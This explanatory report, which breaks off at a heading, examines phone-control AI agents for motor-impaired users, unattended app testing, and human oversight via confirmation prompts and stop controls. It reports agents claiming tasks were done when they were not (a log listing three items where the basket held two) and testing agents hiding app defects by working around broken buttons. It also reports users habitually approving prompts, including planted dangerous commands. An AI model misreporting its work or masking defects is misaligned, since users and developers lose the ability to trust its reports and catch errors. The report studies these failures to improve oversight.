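There is a persuasive case for letting users with motor impairments decide for themselves whether an unreliable agent is worth using when the risks fall on them, provided they know how often and how it fails. Adults without impairments already make this choice about other software, and it would be odd to deny it to people whose alternative is worse. The argument doesn't cover errors that also harm other people, such as sending a private message to the wrong person. Consent is also less meaningful when the user has no good alternative.

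An agent might also give users more privacy than a human helper who reads their messages and types their passwords, but this depends on where the data go. Silverman and colleagues found that 60% of blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 16% would if the tool shared them with a technology company. An agent that sends screenshots of a user's bank account to a company's server may therefore not feel more private than a human helper.

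### What people want to control themselves

*Game Accessibility Through Shared Control for People With Upper-Limb Impairments* (Mascetti, Manzoni and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 people who played Rocket League, a football game with cars, once with a human partner and once with a software one. Before playing, they divided six controls between themselves and the partner. Eleven kept the steering, although one of them shared it, and nine kept the accelerator. Most left jumping and braking to the partner. Two people who found games quite difficult kept only the steering.

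Seven participants preferred the human partner and five preferred the software. Those who preferred the human often mentioned being able to talk, agree on tactics and ask for a particular move. Those who preferred the software liked its skill and not needing another person. "I did not have to ask somebody else for help," one of them said. Ten of the 13 would have continued using the software at home, including several who preferred the human partner. Seven said they couldn't have played at all without a partner.

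The software also confused people. One participant believed he had made a good jump that the software had made, while another blamed herself for the software's misses. She had also handed over the steering, and didn't realize that when the car turned away from the ball, it was going to collect fuel. Participants suggested on-screen arrows or spoken explanations to indicate what the software was about to do.

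The results don't transfer directly to phones, because people play games for the fun of controlling them and nobody loses money when a car misses a ball. Few people would insist on working through a taxi app's menus themselves. The equivalent of steering is probably choosing the destination, the car and the price, and an agent could leave those choices to the user while it handles the other screens. It should also record which actions were its own and which were the user's. Otherwise, a switch user may assume that their own mistimed press caused a wrong order.

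Silverman and colleagues asked about AI in general rather than phone-control agents, and only 159 of their respondents reported a physical disability. They surveyed only people who already used AI, so the results leave out anyone who had given up on it. About 11% of disabled respondents described harm from a voice assistant's mistake, the same share as among the 665 respondents without disabilities. The groups differed more in how much they depended on the tools. Disabled respondents more often connected reliability with access and independence, while others talked more about convenience. One respondent wanted the assistant to report when an action hadn't worked. Another found it "extremely stressful" when an update changed how their screen reader and voice assistant worked, in an incident that involved an emergency.

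### What accessibility claims rest on

A search of recent papers found no trial of a phone-control agent with motor-impaired users, though companies may have run some without publishing them. The closest field evidence comes from blind people using desktop computers. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent for three weeks and collected 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The agent ran on GPT-5 and completed 52.5% of them. Four other models did worse when the researchers re-ran the same commands.

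A 52.5% success rate would exceed the 38% threshold in the taxi example but fall far short of the 95% threshold. However, blind users and switch users have different difficulties, and newer models would probably score higher. The study is more useful as a warning that real users' commands can be much harder than benchmark tasks.

Without trials, the case for phone-control agents as an accessibility tool is mostly an inference from two premises: switches and gaze control are slow, and agents can operate apps. *Toward a Human-Centered Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2025) states that agents improve accessibility when developers combine them with screen readers and speech-to-text software. *See-Control* (2025), which presents an agent that operates a phone with a robotic arm, supports its claim with a questionnaire in which 22 of 25 people thought such an assistant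 would make everyday life much more convenient. The researchers report that the respondents had a wide range of ages and educational backgrounds, but this is little evidence of whether a person with a motor impairment could use the arm.

The inference is plausible, and the typing speeds alone show how much users could gain. But the times for instruction and repair in the break-even table are guesses. A trial with switch users could measure those times and record how often a failure left somebody waiting for a carer.

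### Dependable errands and a working fallback

Most users with motor impairments would probably be better off with an agent that does 20 regular errands dependably than with one that attempts everything and fails unpredictably. They could save those errands as requests and stop checking every step. At ten requests a day, a 99% success rate means a failure about every ten days, which is tolerable if the agent stops and reports the problem. For the user to need a carer's help no more than once a month, at most one run in 300 can end in a state they can't get out of.

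The user's existing access method has to keep working while the agent runs. Agents that use the phone's main screen could interfere with it, because the screen may change between the click that selects a row and the click that selects an item. Android's planned interface for agents avoids some of this interference by running apps on a virtual display in the background.

An agent should also never turn off an access method while changing settings. Apple's *Use Switch Control to navigate your iPhone, iPad or iPod touch* explains that users can turn Switch Control on in the settings, or exit it by pressing a physical button three times. A user who can't touch the screen or press that button might need another person to turn Switch Control back on.

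Developers need to test the fallback with the person who will use it, under realistic conditions. In the game study, one participant tried the controls beforehand but discovered only while playing that he struggled to press the button he had chosen for braking. Someone who relies on eye tracking indoors may need a switch outdoors to take over from an agent.

### Logins, captchas and other dead ends

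Login pages can block even an agent that makes no mistakes. Captchas are designed to keep automated software out, so an agent should hand them to the user, who may be unable to solve them. Time limits can also be too short for the user. At the average scanning speed, entering a six-digit security code takes about 43 seconds, but many authenticator apps replace the code every 30 seconds.

Identity checks and online tests can make people depend on someone else's help. One respondent to the survey by Silverman and colleagues had to submit a video showing a 270-degree view of their face for a job application. They couldn't hold the phone or turn their head to the right, so a caregiver had to help. Another respondent, who was blind, closed their screen reader for an online test because of warnings against running other applications, and hired a friend to click the buttons.

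An agent can't fix these barriers, but it can help users prepare for them. It should confirm that the user is logged in before it starts a task such as filling a shopping basket. If the app still asks for verification, the agent should save its progress, explain what the app requires, and leave the phone on a screen where the user's access method works. Where possible, it should offer a route that the user has completed before, such as a passkey or a phone call. A user who has to wait for a carer should be able to resume later from the same point.

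### Emergency calls

Respondents to the survey by Silverman and colleagues reported that voice assistants had called emergency services by mistake. The opposite error, failing to place a call the user needs, could be fatal. Success rates are of little use for judging how reliably an agent handles emergency calls, because people make so few that the agent could fail at every one without visibly lowering its average.

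Finding and tapping through the phone app is also too slow and fragile for emergency calls. An early version of Minitap's agent took 281 seconds per task. A clear request for help should bypass the agent and go straight to the phone's calling function, and it should work even when the agent is busy, has crashed or has no connection to its model. The agent should never dial an emergency number as a step in another task.

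Asking for confirmation would prevent accidental calls, but someone who is choking or has dropped their switch can't confirm. A better default after a clear request would be to announce the call and place it after a few seconds unless the user cancels. An on-screen cancel button would be useless to someone who needs 12 seconds to select it, so a single press of the switch should be enough. A spasm could then cancel an intended call, so the phone should say that it has cancelled the call and immediately offer to call again.

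## What unattended app testing needs from an agent

An agent that runs unattended app tests has to produce correct verdicts, which is a different skill from completing tasks. A switch user who watches an agent order a taxi can see where it goes wrong, but nobody watches a nightly test run, and developers have little reason to look at passed tests the next morning.

### Where wrong results come from

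Take a test that puts an item in a shopping basket and checks the total. It can produce a wrong result in three ways:

- The agent fails to operate the app, for instance by adding the product next to the right one.
- The test oracle, meaning the rule or judge that decides whether the app behaved correctly, misjudges the outcome. It might reject a correct total because it includes delivery.
- The app behaves inconsistently. The server might update the total within a second one night and take eight seconds the next.

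An unattended test can fail because the agent needs improvement, the test is not precise enough, or the app or its servers need work, but the morning report shows the same fail in each case.

In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) tried to keep an agent's mistakes from being counted as test failures. They worked with websites rather than phones. Before each step, their software checks that the page contains the element the agent needs. After the step, it checks that the page has changed and that the agent reports having finished. If either check fails, the verdict is "inconclusive". The verdict is "fail" only if the agent completes every step and the page then doesn't meet the test's conditions.

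A third verdict, "inconclusive", is a good idea, but it can hide defects. A dead button also leaves the page unchanged, so that defect ends up among the inconclusive results, and a team that ignores those will miss it. The final check also leans towards passing, because a test that doesn't meet a fixed logical rule goes to a language model, which can still pass it. This prevents some false alarms at the risk of missing defects.

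The models were unreliable both in carrying out test steps and in checking results. Some reported a successful click when they had clicked the wrong thing, so a later check failed and the failure was blamed on the website. When asked to check that the term "Course" was present four times, some models looked for exactly four occurrences and others for at least four. The same model could change its interpretation between runs.

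Of the eight open models in the study, only Llama 3.1 70B reached 93.3% accuracy on every kind of step, a standard taken from industrial quality control. That standard is too low for a test with many steps. Even at 98% accuracy per step, roughly Llama's level, an agent has only about an 82% chance of completing ten steps without an error, if errors are independent. Newer models would probably do better.

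### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the app and the test have not changed. Ordinary scripts have this problem, often because of timing, and an agent adds variation in its own behavior.

The best industrial figures come from Volvo. In *Build or Adopt?*, Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared agents on the company's Android-based in-car screens. They derived 66 tasks from Volvo's existing tests, such as opening the climate app and turning the floor air on and off again, and ran each task twice on a test rig. One agent used software Volvo built for the purpose. The others used Claude Code and OpenCode, general-purpose agent programs designed mainly for coding, with the same models and the same tools for operating the screen.

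Between the two runs, outcomes differed for 2–3% of tasks with Volvo's own software and 5–9% with the general-purpose programs. Two runs can't reveal all the flaky tests, since a test that fails one time in ten gives mixed results in only 18% of pairs of runs.

The researchers also ran 56 tasks in Google Maps and Booking.com on phones, three times each. In Google Maps, 35–48% of tasks had mixed results with Volvo's software and 13–25% with the general-purpose programs. The phone tasks stated only a goal, whereas the in-car tests prescribed each step, which probably explains much of the difference between phone and in-car results. The extra run also gave each task another chance to vary.

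An agent with low flakiness can still give wrong verdicts. On the in-car tests, each agent succeeded in only 55–61% of runs. If every task had a 60% chance of success on each run, about 48% of tasks would have had mixed results across two runs. The actual share was at most 9%, so most tasks that failed once failed again. Salva and Taguelmimt also found that Qwen 3 14B consistently got some tests wrong.

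The success rate doesn't measure how often agents raise false alarms, however. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged from the records whether each run had achieved the test's goal. A failed run could reflect an agent's mistake or a fault in the car's software, and the agent may have reported success anyway. To check GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments, the researchers labelled one round of Booking.com runs by hand. Its verdicts matched theirs on every run with a clear outcome. The remaining 12% of runs came from three tasks with debatable criteria, such as whether stopping at the payment screen counts as success. Even a better judge couldn't have settled those without a more precise task description.

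### A thousand tests a night

Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests a night and 1% of them encounter a real defect. The agent detects 90% of these defects but also reports 5% of healthy tests as failed. The team then gets 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so only about 15% of the alarms are real. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, checking the false ones takes more than eight hours.

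In general, if π is the share of tests that meet a defect, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Because healthy tests outnumber broken ones by 99 to 1, f matters far more than d. Cutting f to 0.5% raises the share of real alarms to 65%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, f has to be about 0.1%, so the agent can fail only about one healthy test in a thousand.

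The team could also repeat tests. The last two rows of the table keep the 5% false-alarm rate and assume that errors in different runs are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, f = 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| One failure, f = 0.5% | 9 | 5 | 65% |
| Three failures in a row | 7.3 | 0.1 | 98% |
| At least two failures in three runs | 9.7 | 7.2 | 58% |

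Requiring three failures in a row nearly removes false alarms and takes only about 70 extra runs, because the team repeats only the tests that failed. But it cuts detection from 90% to 73% (0.9³). Requiring two failures out of three raises detection to 97%, but the team must run every test at least twice.

If the agent makes the same mistake every time, repeating the tests still leaves the team with 50 false alarms. The Volvo results suggest that step-by-step tests are closer to this case. It therefore makes sense to first rewrite or replace the tests that always fail on a working app, then use repeat runs to filter out the flaky ones.

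Repeat runs can also filter out real bugs. If a timing-dependent defect appears in only three runs out of ten, requiring three failures in a row catches it about 3% of the time. The team should record mixed results instead of discarding them as noise.

### Why a good assistant can be a poor tester

*GUITester* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a to-do app whose "Clear Completed" button doesn't remove completed tasks. A good assistant notices that nothing has happened and looks for another way to remove them, perhaps deleting them one by one, so the user still gets the tidy list they wanted. A tester that does the same hides the defect, and an oracle that checks only the final list will pass the test.

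Agents can also miss a defect by mistaking it for their own error. When a tap has no effect, they tend to assume that they tapped in the wrong place, which is often true, so they log a broken button as a misplaced tap.

Gao and colleagues collected 26 real defects from 12 Android apps and wrote 143 tasks in which an agent would encounter them. They told the agents to act as test engineers and report anything that didn't work. The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, found the defect in 16.7% of tasks in a single run and 27.0% in at least one of three runs. Mobile-Agent-V3, a system of several cooperating agents designed for completing tasks, found the defect in 0.9% of tasks.

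The GUITester system separates noticing a problem from explaining it. One component plans the route and adds small tests along the way, such as submitting an empty search. After each action, a monitor compares the screen with the expected result. If they don't match, it stops the subtask before the agent can work around the problem. Another component reviews the screenshots, with the tapped points marked, and decides whether the agent or the app was at fault.

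With UI-TARS-1.5-7B operating the app, GUITester found 28.1% of the defects in one run and 47.9% in three. GUI-Owl-32B, the model behind Mobile-Agent-V3, found 2.8% on its own and 11.8% as part of GUITester. Some of that gain may come from the additional models GUITester uses for planning and monitoring.

The detection rate of 90% in the nightly example therefore looks optimistic, although a test that states exactly what to check should catch more than an agent looking for anything unusual. The published scores also imply that GUITester was right in only about 38% of the tasks in which it reported a defect. Since every task contained a defect, the study doesn't show how often GUITester would report defects in apps that have none.

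A tester at Volvo described the same problem in daily work. After a model update, the agent kept trying to complete a task instead of reporting that the app had crashed. Khoee and colleagues advise teams to instruct or force agents to stop and report when the app fails. They also point out that recovery isn't always a workaround. In Google Maps and Booking.com, runs that recovered from the agent's own errors passed through as many of the expected screens as runs without errors. But nobody had broken those apps on purpose, so this doesn't show what the agents would do if a button didn't work.

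Workarounds are easy to overlook because they shorten the list of fails in the morning report. If the agent in the nightly example started working around half the defects it now catches, true alarms would fall from 9 to 4.5.

#### Bugs off the beaten path

An agent can't report a bug that it never triggers. *Improving Random Testing via LLM-powered UI Tarpit Escaping for Mobile Apps* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a crash in the podcast app AntennaPod that occurs when a user who is selecting several items opens a podcast's preview page, subscribes, and then goes back. A language model is unlikely to start from the multiple-selection mode, since it isn't part of any obvious task. Random tapping eventually triggers the crash, but in most of the 12 apps studied, it spent nearly half its time stuck on similar screens.

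Xu and colleagues combined the two approaches in a tool that taps at random and, whenever it gets stuck, uses a language model to suggest a way out. It found 75 different crashes in the 12 apps, 34 of them previously unknown. An agent that always behaves sensibly would probably have missed many of these.

A nightly test run that passes is evidence only about the paths the tests took. In *GraphDroid*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared their tool with six others on a benchmark of 52 reproducible crashes. Their tool found the most, 13. Crashes are the easiest defects to recognise, so it presumably missed most of the other 39 because it never triggered them.

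### What companies have reported

WeChat Pay, the Chinese payment app, was an early adopter of agents for app testing. In *XUAT-Copilot*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a group of cooperating agents that took over writing test scripts, the last labour-intensive stage of the app's acceptance testing. They report that the group was nearly as effective as human testers, succeeded on the first attempt more often than a single agent, and saved considerable work in the formal testing environment. The models of that time are now obsolete, so the project is mainly of historical interest.

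*Streamlining Acceptance Test Generation for Mobile Applications Through Large Language Models* (Fonseca, Lima and Faria, 2025) describes how BMW used language models to write tests for the MyBMW app from 13 real development tickets and the related code changes. The models wrote ordinary scripts, and the scripts alone operated the app during the tests. Such scripts behave the same way every night as long as the app does.

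The system generated 89 tests, compared them with written descriptions of the expected behaviour, and kept 48, all of which ran successfully. Generating all the material for one ticket took just over four minutes on a laptop, and some developers estimated that it saved them a full day. The nine people surveyed were enthusiastic, but they had all worked on the tickets.

Each generated script opens the changed screen by a realistic route and returns to the start, so without an added check it could pass even if a figure on that screen is wrong. Fonseca and colleagues didn't measure how many defects the tests caught or how many false alarms they raised. Still, generated scripts are a good choice for routes that rarely change, because they remove the agent's variation from the nightly run.

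In Volvo's comparison, its own agent cost $0.13 per in-car test, while Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 cost $4.97. Khoee and colleagues nevertheless estimate that, at 60 tests a night, switching to a general-purpose program would cut the total cost by 3–66%, because Volvo would need fewer engineers to maintain its software. The estimate includes only engineering and model use, not the testers' time. At the measured rates of flakiness, testers would have three to five inconsistent tests to sort out instead of one or two.

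*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay, proposes that an agent save each successful route from one night to the next, with a note of where it applies and a link to the run that produced it. A new route is tentative until it has worked again in two separate sessions. When the app's version changes, the route becomes suspect, and if a check on the current screen fails, the agent stops using it.

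On six difficult tasks with three runs each, the system completed all 18 runs with its memory and 3 of 18 without it. However, a simpler agent that had no memory but examined the current screen more closely completed all 12 runs on an earlier set of the difficult tasks, so memory seems to have compensated for a weakness in this system. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their software differs from the proposed design and that they can't confirm it enforces all the rules.

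The study makes a stronger case for discarding old routes. It lists 13 instances in nine apps where an update had made a remembered instruction wrong. After an update to WPS Office, for example, the old position of one template category opened a different category. None of the 13 was a confirmed bug, so the study doesn't show that memory helps an agent find defects. Memory might even hide them, because an agent that remembers a detour around a broken button could keep avoiding that button every night.

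None of these four studies reports how often the agent failed tests of working features or passed tests of broken ones. Anyone considering such a system should ask for both rates. A team can also measure them by running its tests on a working version of the app and on copies with deliberately broken features. The number of runs needed depends on the rates the team wants to demonstrate.

### Whether test devices make failure harmless

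Errors that stay on the phone matter less in testing than on somebody's personal phone, because a test phone contains nothing of value. If the agent deletes all the photos or changes every setting, somebody can wipe the phone and start again. For errors of this kind, that is a fair argument for accepting a less reliable agent.

Many committing actions take effect outside the phone. If the phone is logged in to a live account with a saved card, an agent that taps "Order" buys something, and wiping the phone doesn't cancel the order. If a developer has copied their own contacts to the phone, a test of the share button can send a message to a customer. Even with a test account, an agent can cause trouble on a live service, for instance by reserving a restaurant's last table.

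The studies avoided these problems through their choice of tasks and test data. Liu and colleagues counted only tasks without payments, orders, account changes, uploads or appointments. BMW's test process often replaces the app's servers with prepared responses. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the results provide little evidence of how an agent would behave while testing a real checkout.

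False passes do the most serious harm. A wrong tap affects one test phone, but a missed defect affects everyone who installs the update, and one in the payment screen could cost far more than anything the agent did to the phone. In the nightly example, ten tests meet a defect and the agent detects each with 90% probability. If its errors are independent, it catches all ten on only 35% of nights, or 4% if the team requires three failures in a row.

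False alarms can contribute to this. A team might block a release whenever any test fails. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 99% of nights would have at least one false alarm, so somebody would need the authority to overrule failed tests. After a few months of mostly false alarms, that person may well overrule a real failure.

An agent on a test device can be allowed more harmless mistakes, but not more wrong verdicts. Giving up and reporting an inconclusive result does little damage, while wrongly reporting a pass may do a great deal. An agent shouldn't be able to approve a release on its own, and tests of payments, logins and data deletion should also have a fixed check of the result that doesn't depend on the agent.

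### Isolation, resets, logs and time limits

Isolation has to cover everything the app can reach. The phone needs its own accounts with no real cards, a payment service in test mode, and contacts that all belong to the team. Prepared server responses are the safest and most repeatable option, but tests that use them can't detect changes to the real server. A reasonable compromise is to use them for most nightly tests and run a smaller set against a separate copy of the servers.

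A reset should restore the app's data and settings. Khoee and colleagues returned the device to its home screen and reopened the app before each task, which doesn't undo changes made by earlier tests. If an agent turns the floor air on and then gets stuck, the next test starts with it on. Wiping a phone doesn't empty a shopping basket stored in the user's account, so the team also has to reset the server's data or create a new account for each test. Remembered routes need the same care because they carry information from one night to the next.

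Logs have to let a developer find out whether the app or the agent caused a failure without rerunning the whole night's tests. For each run, Volvo's agent saves all prompts and responses, along with the screenshot, reasoning and action at every step. Its testers valued this visibility most, but some still had to repeat a failed test by hand. The log should also record the app and model versions, because a model update at Volvo made the agent misjudge whether music was playing and fail tests that had passed before.

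Ideally, software can replay the recorded taps without a model on the same version of the app. If a tap lands on a button and the button still doesn't respond, the app is probably at fault. A successful replay suggests that the agent or timing caused the original failure.

The log must contain what was on the screen, as well as what the agent meant to reach. Liu and colleagues withdrew the conclusions of one experiment partly because its 120 records relied on planned labels such as "search results". The archive held only 26 representative screenshots for those records, and some didn't clearly show the screen named in the label.

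Time limits are harder to set. Gao and colleagues found that agents sometimes reported a page as defective because it took six or seven seconds to load. Waiting longer would avoid those false alarms, but it would slow every test and could hide faults that appear only briefly. The limit should come from the app's requirements. If a page has to load within five seconds, seven seconds is a defect, and otherwise the agent should wait.

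Each test also needs an overall time limit, so that one stuck agent doesn't delay the others. A run that reaches the limit should count as inconclusive, unless the log shows that the app froze. One Volvo tester estimated that 60 tests take about five hours. At that speed, a team would need eleven devices to finish 1,000 tests in an eight-hour night, not counting repeat runs.

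## Human oversight by confirmation, monitoring and takeover

There are five common ways to involve a person, and they differ mainly in when that person can give input. A developer can read the log of a nightly test run the next morning, but someone ordering a taxi has to catch a wrong address before the agent taps the last button.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
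| Approval of every action | Approves each tap, swipe or text entry in advance | Can take as much effort as doing the task |
| Approval of committing actions | Approves only steps such as paying, sending or deleting | The agent has to recognise those steps |
| Monitoring with a stop button | Watches the run and interrupts it if something goes wrong | Errors go through unless the person reacts in time |
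| Review afterwards | Checks the result or the log | Too late for irreversible errors |
| Escalation to a person on call | Responds when an unattended run stops and sends an alert | The person may be asleep or far from the device |

Confirmation and monitoring also differ in what happens when the user does nothing. If the user has fallen asleep, an agent that needs approval waits, while an agent that the user is only supposed to monitor carries on.

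### What products require

Gemini's screen automation uses both takeover and confirmation. According to Google's help page as of June 2026, Gemini may ask the user to take control to enter passwords or payment details, sign in, create an account or finalise a transaction. It also "aims to ask" for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a detail such as the delivery address. Google doesn't guarantee that Gemini will ask in either case, and warns that the agent might buy something without permission or report that a task is done when it isn't.

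Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, a page in its online store, makes the much stronger promise that Gemini "never spends your money or finalizes a booking" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. The help page is probably the better guide to what users can rely on.

The open version of Zhipu's AutoGLM asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and hands control to the user for logins and verification codes.

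Google also expects users to keep watching. Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* quoted text from a February 2026 beta of the Google app: "You're responsible for what it does on your behalf, so supervise it closely." The text also advised against using the feature in emergencies. In the June help page, Google again held users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases, and told them not to use it in emergencies or for tasks involving sensitive information. Google called monitoring the most important protection.

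Google's *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026) promises in its main text that Gemini will work in the background and leave the user free to keep using the phone. A footnote adds, "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed." It is hard to see how a user could supervise Gemini closely while using the phone for something else.

### A person in the loop as a substitute for reliability

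Human supervision may not make an unreliable agent acceptable, because the user may prevent only some of its errors. Suppose the agent picks the wrong address in one run out of 50. To prevent this error, the user has to be watching, notice it, stop the agent in time and know what to do next. If each of these happens 80% of the time, given that the previous ones did, the user prevents 41% of the errors (0.8⁴).

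A confirmation prompt makes oversight easier because the agent gets the user's attention and waits. But the agent has to ask, and the user has to recognise a wrong action. OpenAI's estimate that confirmations reduced Operator's risk by about 90% therefore looks optimistic. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases that required it. If it asked before the same share of its wrong actions, users would have had to reject about 98% of the wrong actions it showed them to achieve that reduction (0.90/0.92).

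### Whether anyone is watching

People who delegate a task generally want to do something else in the meantime. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed 12 employees of a large technology company using Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Eight wanted to leave it running and come back later, largely because it was slow. Fowler had also walked away from his computer when Operator bought the eggs.

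Users who monitor an agent have a lot to follow. Many agents show their written plan next to the live screen, and participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had to divide their attention between the two. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe.

People also tend to supervise an agent less closely as it becomes more reliable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) cites decades of research on automation in which reliable systems made people complacent and less likely to monitor them. In the paper's interviews with 12 regular AI users, one described checking a system's work at first and stopping once it seemed to do a good job. If a user runs ten tasks a day, an agent that fails in one run out of ten gives them a reminder to check about once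 a day, while an agent that fails in one run out of 1,000 does so about every three months.

People who let an agent work without approvals aren't always being careless. The Decoder reported on a February 2026 Anthropic study of people using its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have learned when to step in.

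### Whether they notice the error

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, while in others it had either a defect that made a check fail visibly or a silent defect that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when they felt very confident. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

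In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one task was to add a pizza to an online order. One participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Across the study's three set tasks, participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, most of them when comparing ticket prices.

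Better displays may not be enough for people to catch an agent's errors reliably. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right with the new display than with the old one.

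#### Habitual approval

The largest set of data on approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of the coding agent approved 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But 62% of users had also stopped some prompts from appearing, either by using a mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

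An experiment in the same article is stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

If users reject 13.6% of the wrong actions they are asked to confirm, prompts that appear in 92% of the necessary cases would prevent only about an eighth of the harm. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for phones. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic was using the results to promote an automatic alternative to prompts. "Pay $31.43 for a dozen eggs" is also easier to judge than a shell command. But even if phone users caught errors five times as often, they would still approve about a third of the wrong actions they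 saw.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Rejecting a plan can just mean the user has changed their mind, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, people seem to engage more with questions about what they want than with technical steps. A confirmation prompt on a phone should therefore show the outcome, such as the recipient and full text of a message, or the items, total price and address of an order. These details should come from the app's current screen, because the agent's log can be wrong, as it was for the garlic puffs.

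### Whether they can stop the agent in time

Suppose an agent acts every three seconds. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, measured about that pace for a desktop agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent taps the wrong item, and a switch user who notices immediately needs eight seconds to reach Stop. The agent acts again after three and six seconds, so two more actions go through. In general, the number of further actions is

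n = ⌊(t_notice + t_stop)/a⌋

where t_notice is the time it takes to notice the error, t_stop the time it takes to select Stop, and a the time between actions. The brackets mean rounding down. If the user takes two seconds to notice, a third action goes through.

Some stop controls take longer to use than others. In Gemini's chat, the user taps "Stop response" and then "Stop task". If each selection takes eight seconds, the agent has time for five more actions. The live notification needs only one tap on "Stop task", although a switch user has to reach it first.

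An agent can choose and order a taxi in as few as two taps, whereas two extra taps in a menu do little harm. Pausing before every step would waste time, since a ten-second pause before each of 20 steps adds more than three minutes to the run. Pausing only before the action that commits the user, such as ordering the taxi, adds ten seconds.

To be useful, the hold must last longer than t_notice + t_stop, and not just on average. Suppose the highlight takes 16 seconds for a full pass and first reaches Stop at eight seconds. A user who misses it gets another chance at 24 seconds. At the 15% rate of timing errors that Bonaker and colleagues cite, a ten-second hold fails about 15% of the time even if the user notices the agent's mistake immediately. A 26-second hold allows a second attempt and fails about 2% of the time (0.15²), if the misses are independent.

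Even a long delay before the agent acts fails if the user isn't looking. Waiting for approval without a time limit and treating silence as a refusal is safer. The agent can leave the basket filled, report that it is waiting and repeat the prompt aloud. If the user answers an hour later, it should check the price and details again before ordering. The wait may cause the user to miss a taxi, but it prevents them from being charged for one they didn't want. Only emergency calls should go ahead without an answer.

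#### Confirming with the user's own access method

The user has to be able to answer a confirmation request with whatever they normally use to control the phone. A "Tap to confirm" button works with a switch only if the highlight can reach it. Some users would also struggle with a face check.

A prompt that appears during a scan may also receive a switch press meant for something else. The phone could ignore presses for the first second or two and then start the highlight on "Cancel", so that an early press would cancel the action, which is annoying but harmless. A short delay between approval and action would also let the user withdraw a mistimed "yes". Nobody seems to have tested these details with switch users, so the right delays have to be found by trial and error with each person.

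### Whether they know what to do next

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. The user may find a half-filled form on a screen they have never seen and not know which entries are wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in industrial automation. As Dissanayake and colleagues summarise it, automation leaves people to supervise a system but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. Similarly, someone who has ordered taxis through an agent for a year may no longer remember how the app works.

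Taking over also takes longer when users can't view the screen quickly. When the blind and low-vision participants in A11y-CUA switched between apps, the screen reader's position often reset, and they had to work out where they were before continuing. A switch user can usually see the screen but may have to scan through it again from the top. After a stop, the agent should therefore list what it has changed, offer to undo the reversible changes and return to a familiar screen. Canceling the task and starting again is often the user's best option, so it should take one selection.

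### How much time the prompts take

If each task needs five prompts and each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, a user with 20 tasks a day spends about 17 minutes a day answering prompts. The table shows how this time changes with the number of prompts, assuming that a switch user presses twice per answer.

| Prompts per task | Time per day | Switch presses per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (every step) | 67 minutes | 800 |
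| 5 | 17 minutes | 200 |
| 1 (the committing action) | 3 minutes | 40 |

At a 90% success rate, the agent saved the switch user in the earlier taxi example 310 seconds per task, and five prompts would reduce that to 260. The user without an impairment saved only 19 seconds per task, so five prompts at four seconds each would cancel out the whole benefit. People who save the most time with an agent can therefore spend the most time supervising it and still benefit. However, 200 extra presses a day may be too much effort for someone who tires quickly.

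At five prompts per task, the user would answer 50 within ten tasks. The drop to 5% in Anthropic's experiment occurred within a single session, so it might be smaller for prompts spread over a day. Even so, a prompt about a harmless step takes time and makes the user more likely to approve the next one without reading it.

An agent can save the user time by asking about several actions together. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, which covers a separate agent that works in a web browser, describes buttons for confirming or declining each task, plus "Confirm all" and "Decline all". A user can tap "Confirm all" without having read every task. It seems better to skip prompts for reversible steps and list those changes daily, each with an undo button. The list would also help the user discover a silently changed setting within a day instead of weeks later. Software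 that decides case by case when to ask could reduce prompts further.

### Pausing when the user has a choice

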